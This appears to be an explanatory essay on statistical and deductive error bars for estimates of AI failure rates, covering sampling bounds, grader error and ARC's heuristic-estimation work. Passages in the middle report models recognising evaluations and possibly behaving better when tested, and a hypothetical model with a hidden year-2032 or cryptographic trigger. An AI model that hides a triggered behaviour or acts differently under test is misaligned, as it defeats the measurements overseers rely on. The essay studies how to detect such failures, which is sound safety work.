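# Error bars on estimates of AI model behaviour that do not come from random sampling

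## Why does random sampling come with an error bar?

An error bar is a range around an estimate that indicates how far the estimate may be from the truth. People who build, test or regulate AI models can use error bars when they estimate how often a model does something, such as getting a medical question wrong or helping with a crime. They usually make the estimate by running the model on a random sample of inputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. They can then use statistics to calculate the error bar with almost no extra work.

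Other methods estimate the frequency without random sampling. Some calculate it from the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are learned in training and determine what the model computes. Others run the model on inputs that somebody has chosen. These estimates may be more accurate than a count from random samples, but they do not automatically come with an error bar, and it is not obvious what an error bar would mean for them.

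### From independent draws to a range

A tester gives the model's behaviour on an input x a score f(x), and wants to estimate the mean of f(x) over a fixed distribution of inputs. For a coding assistant built on a language model, x might be a user's request together with the project files, and f(x) might be 1 if the assistant deletes a file that the user never asked it to touch, and 0 otherwise. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, but we can treat the random numbers they use as part of x. The mean of f is then the assistant's failure rate, p. It depends on the distribution as well as the assistant, since professional programmers and beginners send different requests.

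Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo, means drawing n inputs independently from the distribution and averaging their scores to get an estimate, p̂, of the true average, p. If single scores have variance σ², the sum of n independent scores has variance nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root, σ/√n, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between p̂ and p. For a score that is always 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), and testers put p̂ in place of the unknown p. Fifty deletions in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 5% and a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points.

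In this derivation, the error depends only on the spread of the scores and the number of runs, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Given these two, the size of the model, the length of the inputs, and how erratically f varies from one input to the next make no difference.

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, here about 3.6% to 6.4%. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, with 1,000 fresh requests each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% describes this procedure, since any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people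 commonly misread a confidence interval as a credible interval, which is a range holding 95% of a probability distribution over the unknown rate. A confidence interval can be computed without such a distribution.

### Bounds that hold at any sample size

The bell curve is an approximation, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for every n when scores are independent and always lie between 0 and 1. It limits the chance that p̂ misses p by t or more to at most 2e^(−2nt²). The proof uses the expected value of e raised to the power s times the total deviation from the mean, for some positive s. Each score multiplies this expected value by at most e^(s²/8). Markov's inequality (a positive quantity can rarely exceed a large multiple of its mean) then limits the chance of overshooting by t to e^(ns²/8 − nst). The best choice, s = 4t, gives e^(−2nt²), and counting undershoots as well doubles it.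 Setting the doubled bound to 5% gives a margin of about 1.36/√n, which is ±4.3 percentage points for the 1,000 coding requests, roughly three times the bell-curve margin.

When every run comes back clean, a tester can use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This upper limit falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after n clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean runs and 1 in a million after 3 million. For 3 million runs, a one-sided Hoeffding bound would be only about 7 in 10,000, because Hoeffding's bound also covers scores that vary as much as fair coin flips. Even a bound of 1 in a million may not be reassuring, since an assistant that handles 100 million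 requests a day could meet it and still delete the wrong file about 100 times a day.

### Where the bell curve fails

The textbook interval works badly when a test finds no failures. The estimated failure rate p̂ is then 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the tester had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues show intervals shrinking this way on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, along with intervals that extend below 0% or above 100%.

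They also measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The simulation drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, but safety testers mostly care about rates near one end of that range, where coverage can be much lower. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average and a tester does 1,000 runs. About 37% of such tests will show no failures and give an interval of zero width at zero, so coverage falls to roughly 63%.

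Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that is easy to compute and works well for rates near 0 and 1, or a credible interval that starts from a uniform distribution over the rate. After 100 runs in which the behaviour never appears, both have an upper limit just under 4%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least its stated coverage but is somewhat too wide. When test questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text, the draws are not independent and all of these formulas need changing.

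Official guidance has begun to recommend such figures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as the file-deletion rate.

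The width of a 95% error bar from random sampling depends on what would vary by chance if the test were repeated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula suits the wider population. A comparison in *New Report*, NIST's summary, shows that the formula gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed benchmark, where the questions would stay the same and only the model's answers could vary. A model that always answered the same way would have no sampling error on that benchmark, because nothing would be left to chance.

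### What the interval leaves out

The tester can calculate the error bar without a theory of the model or access to its weights. The only assumption is that the inputs were drawn independently from the stated distribution, which the tester controls. But the guarantee covers only the mean of f under the input distribution and scoring method used, which often differs from what people want to know.

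The inputs a model receives can change after release. If the requests that trigger a failure become 1,000 times as common, a bound of 1 in a million on the failure rate becomes 1 in 1,000. If those requests were absent from the test distribution, the test gives no bound. Some tests deliberately use inputs that differ from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's models, gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on prompts that attacker models wrote. Those intervals apply to further prompts of the same kind. OpenAI also warns that error rates on another set of tests, which it built from difficult conversations, do not represent average traffic.

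*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to narrow this gap by replaying past user conversations with a new model in place of the old one. It reports that when the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a baseline of challenging prompts. When rates changed less, the replay estimates were closer to the new model's actual rate than the previous model's known rate was in only three of nine categories. Differences between the replay environment and the real product caused more of the remaining error than changes in the conversations did, and a standard error doesn't account for either.

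The grader can also introduce error. In large tests, f(x) is usually another language model's verdict, so the interval is for the rate of failure verdicts, which can differ from the rate of actual failures. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes files once in 10,000 runs and the grader raises a false alarm once in 1,000. The measured rate will settle near 11 in 10,000, and more runs will only narrow the interval around that wrong number. If the grader instead misses half of all failures, n clean verdicts support an upper bound of 6/n, not 3/n. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample, which at least lets them estimate such corrections.

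The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Every input in the sample may carry the same signs of being a test, in which case drawing more inputs does not help.

It is now well established that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with public weights all represent the difference between evaluation and deployment in some of their layers.

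It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values slant their answers, included experiments in which each prompt opened with a note that it was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* compared answers from eight open-weight models with and without a remark in the model's reasoning that this might be a test, and found only small differences across four benchmarks. That comparison could not measure the effect of awareness that a model leaves unstated, and the models in the first study read outright that they were being evaluated, which they would otherwise have had to guess. The effect probably varies a good deal between behaviours, and nobody can yet give a figure for it that a tester could add to an interval.

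OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The previous model did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. A reader who knows the number of runs can use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on Astra's rate. But a critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra's written reasoning turned to how it would be graded in half of the runs of OpenAI's headline test of this sort. If Astra held back because it suspected a test, the bound is correct for tests, but we can learn little from it about Astra's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

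Replayed conversations also help here because they come from real use and so look like it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models judged replayed conversations to be evaluations about as often as they judged live traffic to be, which was not true of traditional tests.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even with the right inputs, a perfect grader and a model that doesn't detect the test, n random samples can't measure probabilities much below 1/n. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment), Hilton considers how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output when it is below one in a billion and the tester can run the model only about a billion times. The interval is still valid there, but it can't distinguish one in ten billion from one in a trillion.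 Hilton cares about such small probabilities mainly because they can grow enormously when the inputs shift. His example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves perfectly if it is not, and does something quite different if it is.

Squared error, the usual measure of an estimate's accuracy, is misleading when failures are rare relative to the number of runs, because it favours always answering "zero", which could never warn anybody of a failure. If the failure rate is p and the number of runs is n, the expected squared error of sampling is p(1 − p)/n. Always answering "zero" without running anything has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/(n + 1). Suppose the failure rate is one in a billion and the model is run a million times. Sampling nearly always finds no failures and also gives an estimate of zero. About one in 1,000 samples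 of this size contains a single failure, which gives an estimate of one in a million, a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates make the expected squared error of sampling a thousand times that of always answering "zero".

For rare events, the important measure of accuracy is the ratio of the estimate q to the true probability p. Getting within about 10% of p by random sampling takes around 100/p runs, or 100 billion if p is one in a billion. Hilton and his collaborators therefore scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero when q equals p and infinite when q is zero, and an estimate ten times too low has a loss nearly five times as large as one ten times too high.

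When a random sample contains no failures, testers can draw from a different distribution that makes failures more common. They then weight each result by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. This is called importance sampling, and it keeps a statistical error bar, but it works only if the tester has some idea where the failures are. In Hilton's example, that means forging newspapers from 2032 well enough to convince a model that looks for inconsistencies. A cryptographic trigger is even harder to sample, because the model can check for it easily but it is practically impossible for anyone to find by search. Someone who could read the weights of Hilton's model, though, might find the branch that tests for the year and estimate how often it fires without producing an input that sets it off.

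## How can model behaviour be estimated without sampling?

A tester can estimate a failure rate without sampling by deducing the model's outputs over the whole input distribution from its weights and architecture. An exact answer is usually infeasible because the numbers inside a model depend on one another in too many ways to track. The method therefore needs a default assumption about the dependencies that nobody has worked out.

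### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a default that mathematicians have long used informally. If we have estimates for the averages of two quantities X and Y, and know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The estimate may be wrong, but we have no reason to think it too high rather than too low, and we keep it until someone finds a relation between X and Y.

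Prime numbers illustrate the presumption of independence. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2, without checking any pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections for other divisors raise the estimate by about 30%. For pairs that differ by 1, the presumption gives the same N/(ln N)², which is far too high. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Each of these corrections is a heuristic argument, which replaces a presumed independence with a relation that somebody has found.

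### A circuit with a shared input

Christiano and colleagues work through a small logic circuit with three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target quantity is the probability that the circuit outputs 1. One wiring that fits their figures is:

- A = z₁ OR z₂, B = z₂ OR z₃, and C = z₁ XOR z₃ (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1)
- D = A AND C, and E = B AND C
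- output = D XOR E

We go through the gates in order and treat the inputs of each gate as independent. A and B are each 0 only if both their inputs are 0, so each is 1 with probability 3/4. C is 1 with probability 1/2. Multiplying these, D and E are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 if D is 1 and E is 0, or the reverse, which gives (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%.

With only eight possible inputs, we can check this by hand. The circuit outputs 1 only for (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), so the true probability is 2/8. The estimates before the last gate were correct, since D and E are each 1 on three of the eight inputs. The error arises at the last gate, because D and E share the input C and tend to be 1 together. Assuming independence gives a probability of 9/64 that both are 1, but the true probability is 16/64. Using the true value gives an output probability of 3/8 + 3/8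 − 2 × 16/64 = 2/8, which is correct. The heuristic argument needed here is a single piece of advice to keep track of how often D and E are both 1.

Nobody could check every input to a circuit with 256 input bits, but the gate-by-gate calculation would still take only one step per gate. Christiano and colleagues note that this kind of reasoning can also distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², both far too small to estimate by sampling.

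### Means and covariances in a neural network

The intermediate values in a neural network are real numbers, and tracking only their means can give badly wrong estimates. For example, if z follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the mean of z × z is 1, but treating the two factors as independent gives 0 × 0 = 0. Tracking covariances as well corrects this error, because E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) holds exactly.

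*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The version of the algorithm called covariance propagation carries a list of means, μ, and a table of covariances, Σ, from layer to layer.

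Multiplying by the weight matrix W changes the mean μ to Wμ and the covariance Σ to WΣWᵀ. These rules are exact for any distribution, so this step introduces no new error.

The activation function is harder. The mean of ReLU(z) depends on the whole distribution of z, and the algorithm has kept only its mean and variance. It therefore swaps the true distribution for a normal one with the same means and covariances, and discards everything else about its shape. Write σ² for a neuron's variance, t for μ/σ, φ for the standard normal density, and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. After ReLU:

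- the new mean is μΦ(t) + σφ(t)
- the new mean square is (μ² + σ²)Φ(t) + μσφ(t), and subtracting the square of the new mean gives the new variance
- the new covariance of neurons i and j is approximately Σᵢⱼ Φ(tᵢ)Φ(tⱼ)

The covariance rule also drops all but the first term of an infinite series in powers of Σᵢⱼ. Wu and colleagues justify this for wide networks with random weights, where the covariance of two different neurons in a layer of n neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its square is much smaller. A neuron's variance does not shrink as n grows, so they calculate variances separately with the full formula.

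The estimate of the mean output is exact for a network with one hidden layer. Normally distributed inputs are still normal after the first weight matrix, and the mean output depends only on the hidden layer's mean activations, because the final step is linear. Errors begin with the second hidden layer, whose inputs have been through an activation function and are no longer normal.

### Higher orders

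Cumulant propagation keeps more of the shape. Cumulants are a family of summary statistics in which the mean comes first and the covariance second. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that means and covariances do not account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

In a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third upwards are zero, so covariance propagation in effect assumes they are zero in every layer. Cumulant propagation instead tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and sets the rest to zero. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a more general form of the presumption of independence, in which we assume, without evidence to the contrary, that any interaction among more than K quantities is explained by interactions within smaller subgroups of them.

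Weight matrices are again easy to handle, because each third cumulant after the matrix is a sum of third cumulants before it, each multiplied by three weights. At the activation function, the higher cumulants add correction terms. For example, if a neuron's input has third cumulant κ₃, the first correction to the neuron's mean output after ReLU is −κ₃μφ(t)/(6σ³).

The amount of computation required limits K. A layer of 256 neurons has a table of 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order entries and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are repeats. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider tracking only a chosen list of cumulants and treating all others as zero. The list then serves as the heuristic argument, since it specifies which relations matter.

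Treating an untracked cumulant as zero can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If we do not track the covariance of X and Z and so set it to 0, the estimated mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative mean. The covariance of X and Z must be at least 0.6, but the algorithm has no step that would reveal this.

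### A numerical case

We can follow the errors in a network with a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The second layer has one neuron, which receives u = h₁ + h₂ − 1 and outputs ReLU(u). Since h₁ + h₂ = |x|, the output is |x| − 1 when |x| exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. Its true mean is 0.167.

The formulas give h₁ and h₂ each a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and both values are exact. The inputs x and −x have covariance −1, and each neuron is active half the time, so the covariance rule gives h₁ and h₂ a covariance of −1 × ½ × ½ = −0.25. The true value is −0.159. The estimated mean of u, 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202, is exact, but its estimated variance, 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.182, is half the true 0.363. The last step treats u as normal and applies the ReLU formula. The table shows the result,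 along with the results of keeping less or more information.

| What we keep about h₁ and h₂ | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.238 |
| Also their covariance, by the one-term rule | 0.088 |
| Their exact covariance instead | 0.153 |
| Also the exact third cumulant of u (0.218) | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The one-term rule does slightly worse here than ignoring the covariance. This is a hard case for the rule, because x and −x are perfectly negatively correlated, and Wu and colleagues designed it for neurons that are nearly unrelated. With the correct covariance, the remaining error comes from treating u as normal, and including the third cumulant removes most of it.

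These methods are less accurate for rare events. To estimate a probability, we can replace the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 when u is above, for example, 3 and 0 otherwise. u exceeds 3 when |x| exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. A normal distribution with the exact mean and variance of u gives about 5 in 100 million, more than a thousand times too low. The first correction for the third cumulant raises this to 1.4 in a million, still 45 times too low. So an approximation that gets the mean output within 10% can be useless for extreme outputs. These methods work much better on wide random networks than on a network with two neurons. Wu and colleagues provide both a theorem and measurements of accuracy for wide random networks.

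### Deductive and deterministic

These calculations are deductive, but not because they use no random numbers. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 inputs with a random-number generator that starts from a fixed seed. This method is deterministic, since anyone who repeats the test will get the same answer, but it is still inductive because it assumes that the untested inputs behave like the 1,000 tested ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that a sampling estimate would be the same if someone had scrambled the circuit so thoroughly that nobody could follow its workings.

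A deductive method can also pick at random what to examine. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post giving one researcher's personal view of the programme at ARC (the Alignment Research Center), includes an example. It uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The aim is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (roughly a billion). The example has two estimators, and both can start by picking m of these numbers at random, working out λ for each and adding up the results.

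The inductive estimator divides the sum by m, as in any random sample. The deductive estimator starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values at different numbers are independent, so the initial estimate for every term is 0. Working out λ for a number replaces its 0 with the known value and leaves the others unchanged, so the deductive estimator divides the sum by 2³⁰. If 520 of 1,000 numbers give +1 and 480 give −1, the sum is 40, so the inductive estimate is 0.04 and the deductive estimate is about 0.00000004.

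The true average is very close to zero, so the deductive estimate is better here, but only because its starting presumption was good. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a case where sampling could do better. A simple heuristic argument puts the average output of some model at 0, and the estimator then runs the model on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a deductive estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, because it has no structural argument that the other inputs give similar outputs. If the model does always output 1, the deductive estimate is off by almost 1. ARC believes that a short explanation must exist in that case, and that an estimator supplied with it would get the right answer.

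ARC usually says "mechanistic" where we say "deductive", and acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 sampled inputs does not count as evidence that they are correlated in general.

The rule leaves some borderline cases. For some activation functions, Wu and colleagues could not solve the one-dimensional integrals exactly, so they approximated them from the function's values at 100 chosen points. They concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic.

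A bigger difficulty is that the requests people send to a chatbot, unlike Wu and colleagues' inputs, don't follow a distribution with a known formula. A tester cannot work out from the weights how many users will ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, on the grounds that the world, unlike the model, has not been optimised to look good to the model's developers, or perhaps to fool them. In the simplest version, the tester fits a formula to a sample of inputs and then calculates the model's average behaviour under that formula. The result would include ordinary sampling error from the first step, any error in the choice of formula, and the error from whatever the calculation discards.

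### Why the Alignment Research Center wants such estimates

The programme mainly targets failures that are too rare to sample. *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for making a model safe, in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the model to make such outputs less likely. To do this, they need to know the probability of a catastrophic output, even when it is tiny.

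ARC illustrates how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million probability, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately, and analysing the conditions themselves might take even fewer.

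ARC doesn't expect the structure of real models to be this simple, or even simple enough for a person to understand. It imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as long as the list of weights, which an algorithm would use to produce the estimate. It hopes to build this explanation during training, as the structure forms, because finding it in the finished weights could be practically impossible. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Christiano and colleagues also hope that such explanations could show why a model gives an answer. For example, if a model predicts a smiling face on a camera feed, the prediction could be based on a smiling person being in the room or on somebody tampering with the camera.

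These estimates depend on getting the relations right. In the small circuit, overlooking one shared input made the estimate nearly twice the true value. If the detector's three conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

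## What is uncertain when nothing was drawn at random?

One overlooked relation can make a deductive estimate badly wrong, so anyone who relies on such an estimate will want an error bar. A confidence interval describes what would happen over repeated random draws, but a deductive calculation involves no random draws. The model's weights and the input distribution fix the target quantity, just as the definition of π fixes its digits. Repeating the calculation gives the same answer with the same error.

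People who have not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π may still say it has a 10% chance of being a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of doubt logical uncertainty and contrasts it with empirical uncertainty. Suppose we know which program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the program computes a distant digit of π, our uncertainty is logical, and we could remove it by doing the calculation ourselves. Our uncertainty is empirical if the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, because no amount of thought will tell us how the coin landed. Sampling error is empirical, because it depends on which inputs happened to come up. When the input distribution has a known formula, the error of a deductive estimate is entirely logical.

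### Degrees of belief

The error bar on a deductive estimate could be a credible interval that expresses the beliefs of somebody who has done only limited calculation. Standard probability theory does not allow for such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists among the basic axioms that every logical truth has probability 1, so if one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner is as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same reasoner would know a model's exact failure rate from its weights and would need no error bar.

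The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed weaker consistency rules for reasoners with limited time. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed others in 1967, which require a reasoner to respect an implication only after proving it. These rules permit doubt about the digit, but they don't determine how much doubt is reasonable.

Garrabrant and colleagues go further, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slow theorem prover produces results. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Their criterion for good prices is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Among other things, they prove that under this criterion, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π,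 the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, the price would reflect the probability that a statement is provable rather than the probability that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing shares across every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far.

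Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a time that could be extremely long, so they guarantee nothing about a single estimate for one network today. Christiano and colleagues add that such an algorithm would not raise its probability that there are infinitely many twin primes after being shown the heuristic argument. It would learn to give such arguments weight only after many predictions based on them had proved accurate.

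A degree of belief also depends on the reasoner. Two careful auditors with different amounts of computing power could report different credible intervals for the same network, and learning the true value would not show that either had reasoned badly.

### Frequencies and worst cases

An error bar is easier to check if it describes how a method performs across many problems. A 95% error bar could mean that, over some class of similar problems, the method's ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. The 10% probability that a digit of π is 7 fits this reading, since about a tenth of the known digits are 7s. A more cautious error bar would give the largest error the method makes on any problem in the class.

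Both kinds of error bar depend on which class we choose. The presumption of independence gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by k, whatever k is. If k is even and no more than 100, the known corrections put the true number between 1.3 and 3.5 times this estimate when N is very large. If k is odd, there is at most one such pair. So if the class is the even values of k up to 100, the estimate is always within a factor of four. If we add the odd values, the estimate is within a factor of four only half the time, and its worst error grows without limit as N increases.

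Twin primes have a gap of 2, which belongs to both classes. Someone who knows that odd and even gaps behave differently will use the class of even gaps, but someone who hasn't noticed this has no reason to prefer that class and will report a much wider error bar for the same estimate. To choose the class well, we need to know which relations matter, which is what we were unsure about.

The same choice arises for neural networks. ARC conjectures that a deductive estimator, given a short explanation of a model's structure, can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The first version of this conjecture required that accuracy for every setting of the weights, which is a worst case, but the explanation could have met the requirement by simply containing the answer. In the version ARC now defends, the model receives an extra input called a context, and the squared error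 must be small on average over random contexts, though still for every setting of the weights. A further variant also averages over the random seeds used in training.

An average of this kind gives an error bar. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of contexts can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, so for at least 99% of them the error is no more than ten times the root-mean-square error. But this error bar applies to a context picked at random, and a developer asking about one particular kind of catastrophe has not picked the question at random. ARC expects good accuracy only on questions that were not chosen to defeat the estimator.

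### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a heuristic estimate may be wrong. One is chance. Their argument gives an expected number of about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but they would not be surprised to find none or several. If each candidate pair were prime independently, the probability would be 37% for no pairs and 2% for four or more. Including the 30% correction for divisors and using a more exact density of primes raises the latter to about 7%, so the actual count of four is mildly surprising.

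The other reason is defeasibility, meaning that somebody may notice a relation that the argument left out. The paper's example is the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. If we treat "is a cube" and "is a sum of two cubes" as independent properties, we should expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. The expected number grows without limit, so the heuristic probability that a solution exists is 1. A search up to a million finds none, an outcome that had a 5% probability under the independence assumption.

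But there is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The heuristic probability then drops from 1 to 0, which is correct, since Fermat's last theorem rules out solutions for every power above 2. For fourth powers, the same initial argument gives a 2.8% probability of a solution, which Christiano and colleagues' corrections reduce to between 1.4% and 2.3%. Nobody could have predicted from the two initial calculations that the first estimate would fall to 0 and the second would change far less.

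Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities measure only the uncertainty from chance. They also do not require a heuristic estimator to be calibrated. Its probabilities therefore differ from the degrees of belief that Garrabrant and colleagues have in mind, who require, among other things, that a good reasoner avoid extreme confidence in a mathematical claim without a proof.

An error of the same size can come from chance or from structure that the argument doesn't account for. Suppose a logic circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, and a simple heuristic argument gives 50%. ARC considers a circuit in which only the first ten input bits affect the output, so the average depends on 1,024 effectively random values. The proportion of 1s among 1,024 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a result of 49%. Now suppose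 that 100 input bits all affect the output. If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were like independent coin flips, the standard deviation would be less than a trillionth of a percentage point. A gap of one point can't be chance in that case, so the circuit must have some structure that the argument leaves out.

Standard deviations like these are easy to calculate and look like ordinary error bars. But they come from the same presumption of independence as the estimate, so they are correct only if that presumption holds.

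### Counting Sudoku grids

A completed Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid of digits from 1 to 9 in which each row, each column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit once. There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ such grids. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) gives two deductive estimates of this number and credits them to Mark Xu.

The cruder one starts from all 9⁸¹ ways of filling the cells. A randomly filled row, column or box contains every digit once with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,070. If we treat the 27 conditions as independent, the estimate is 9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷, or about 0.00003 grids.

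The other estimate starts from the (9!)⁹ ways of filling the nine boxes correctly. Each row takes three different digits from each of three boxes, and there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ordered choices per box. Of the 504³ possible rows, 9! contain every digit once, or about 1 in 353. Multiplying (9!)⁹ by this fraction once for each of the nine rows and nine columns, as if they were independent, gives about 15,218 grids, which is still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

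Most of this error comes from overlooking one relation. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if the top two rows each contain every digit once, the bottom row must too. The estimate instead gave this a probability of 1 in 353. The same holds for columns, so the mistake occurs six times, and correcting it raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

Kevin Kilfoil's estimate uses an exact count for each set of three boxes. Of the ways to fill three neighbouring boxes so that each box is valid on its own, exactly 1 in 50,400 also satisfies their three rows. Applying this fraction three times for the rows and three times for the columns gives (9!)⁹/50,400⁶, or about 6.66 × 10²¹. This still assumes that the row conditions are independent of the column conditions, but it is only 0.2% too low.

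| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated number of grids |
|---|---|
| All 27 conditions as independent | 0.00003 |
| Boxes exactly, rows and columns as independent | 15,218 |
| Also that the third row or column follows from the other two | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Exact count for each set of three boxes (Kilfoil) | 6.66 × 10²¹ |
| True number | 6.67 × 10²¹ |

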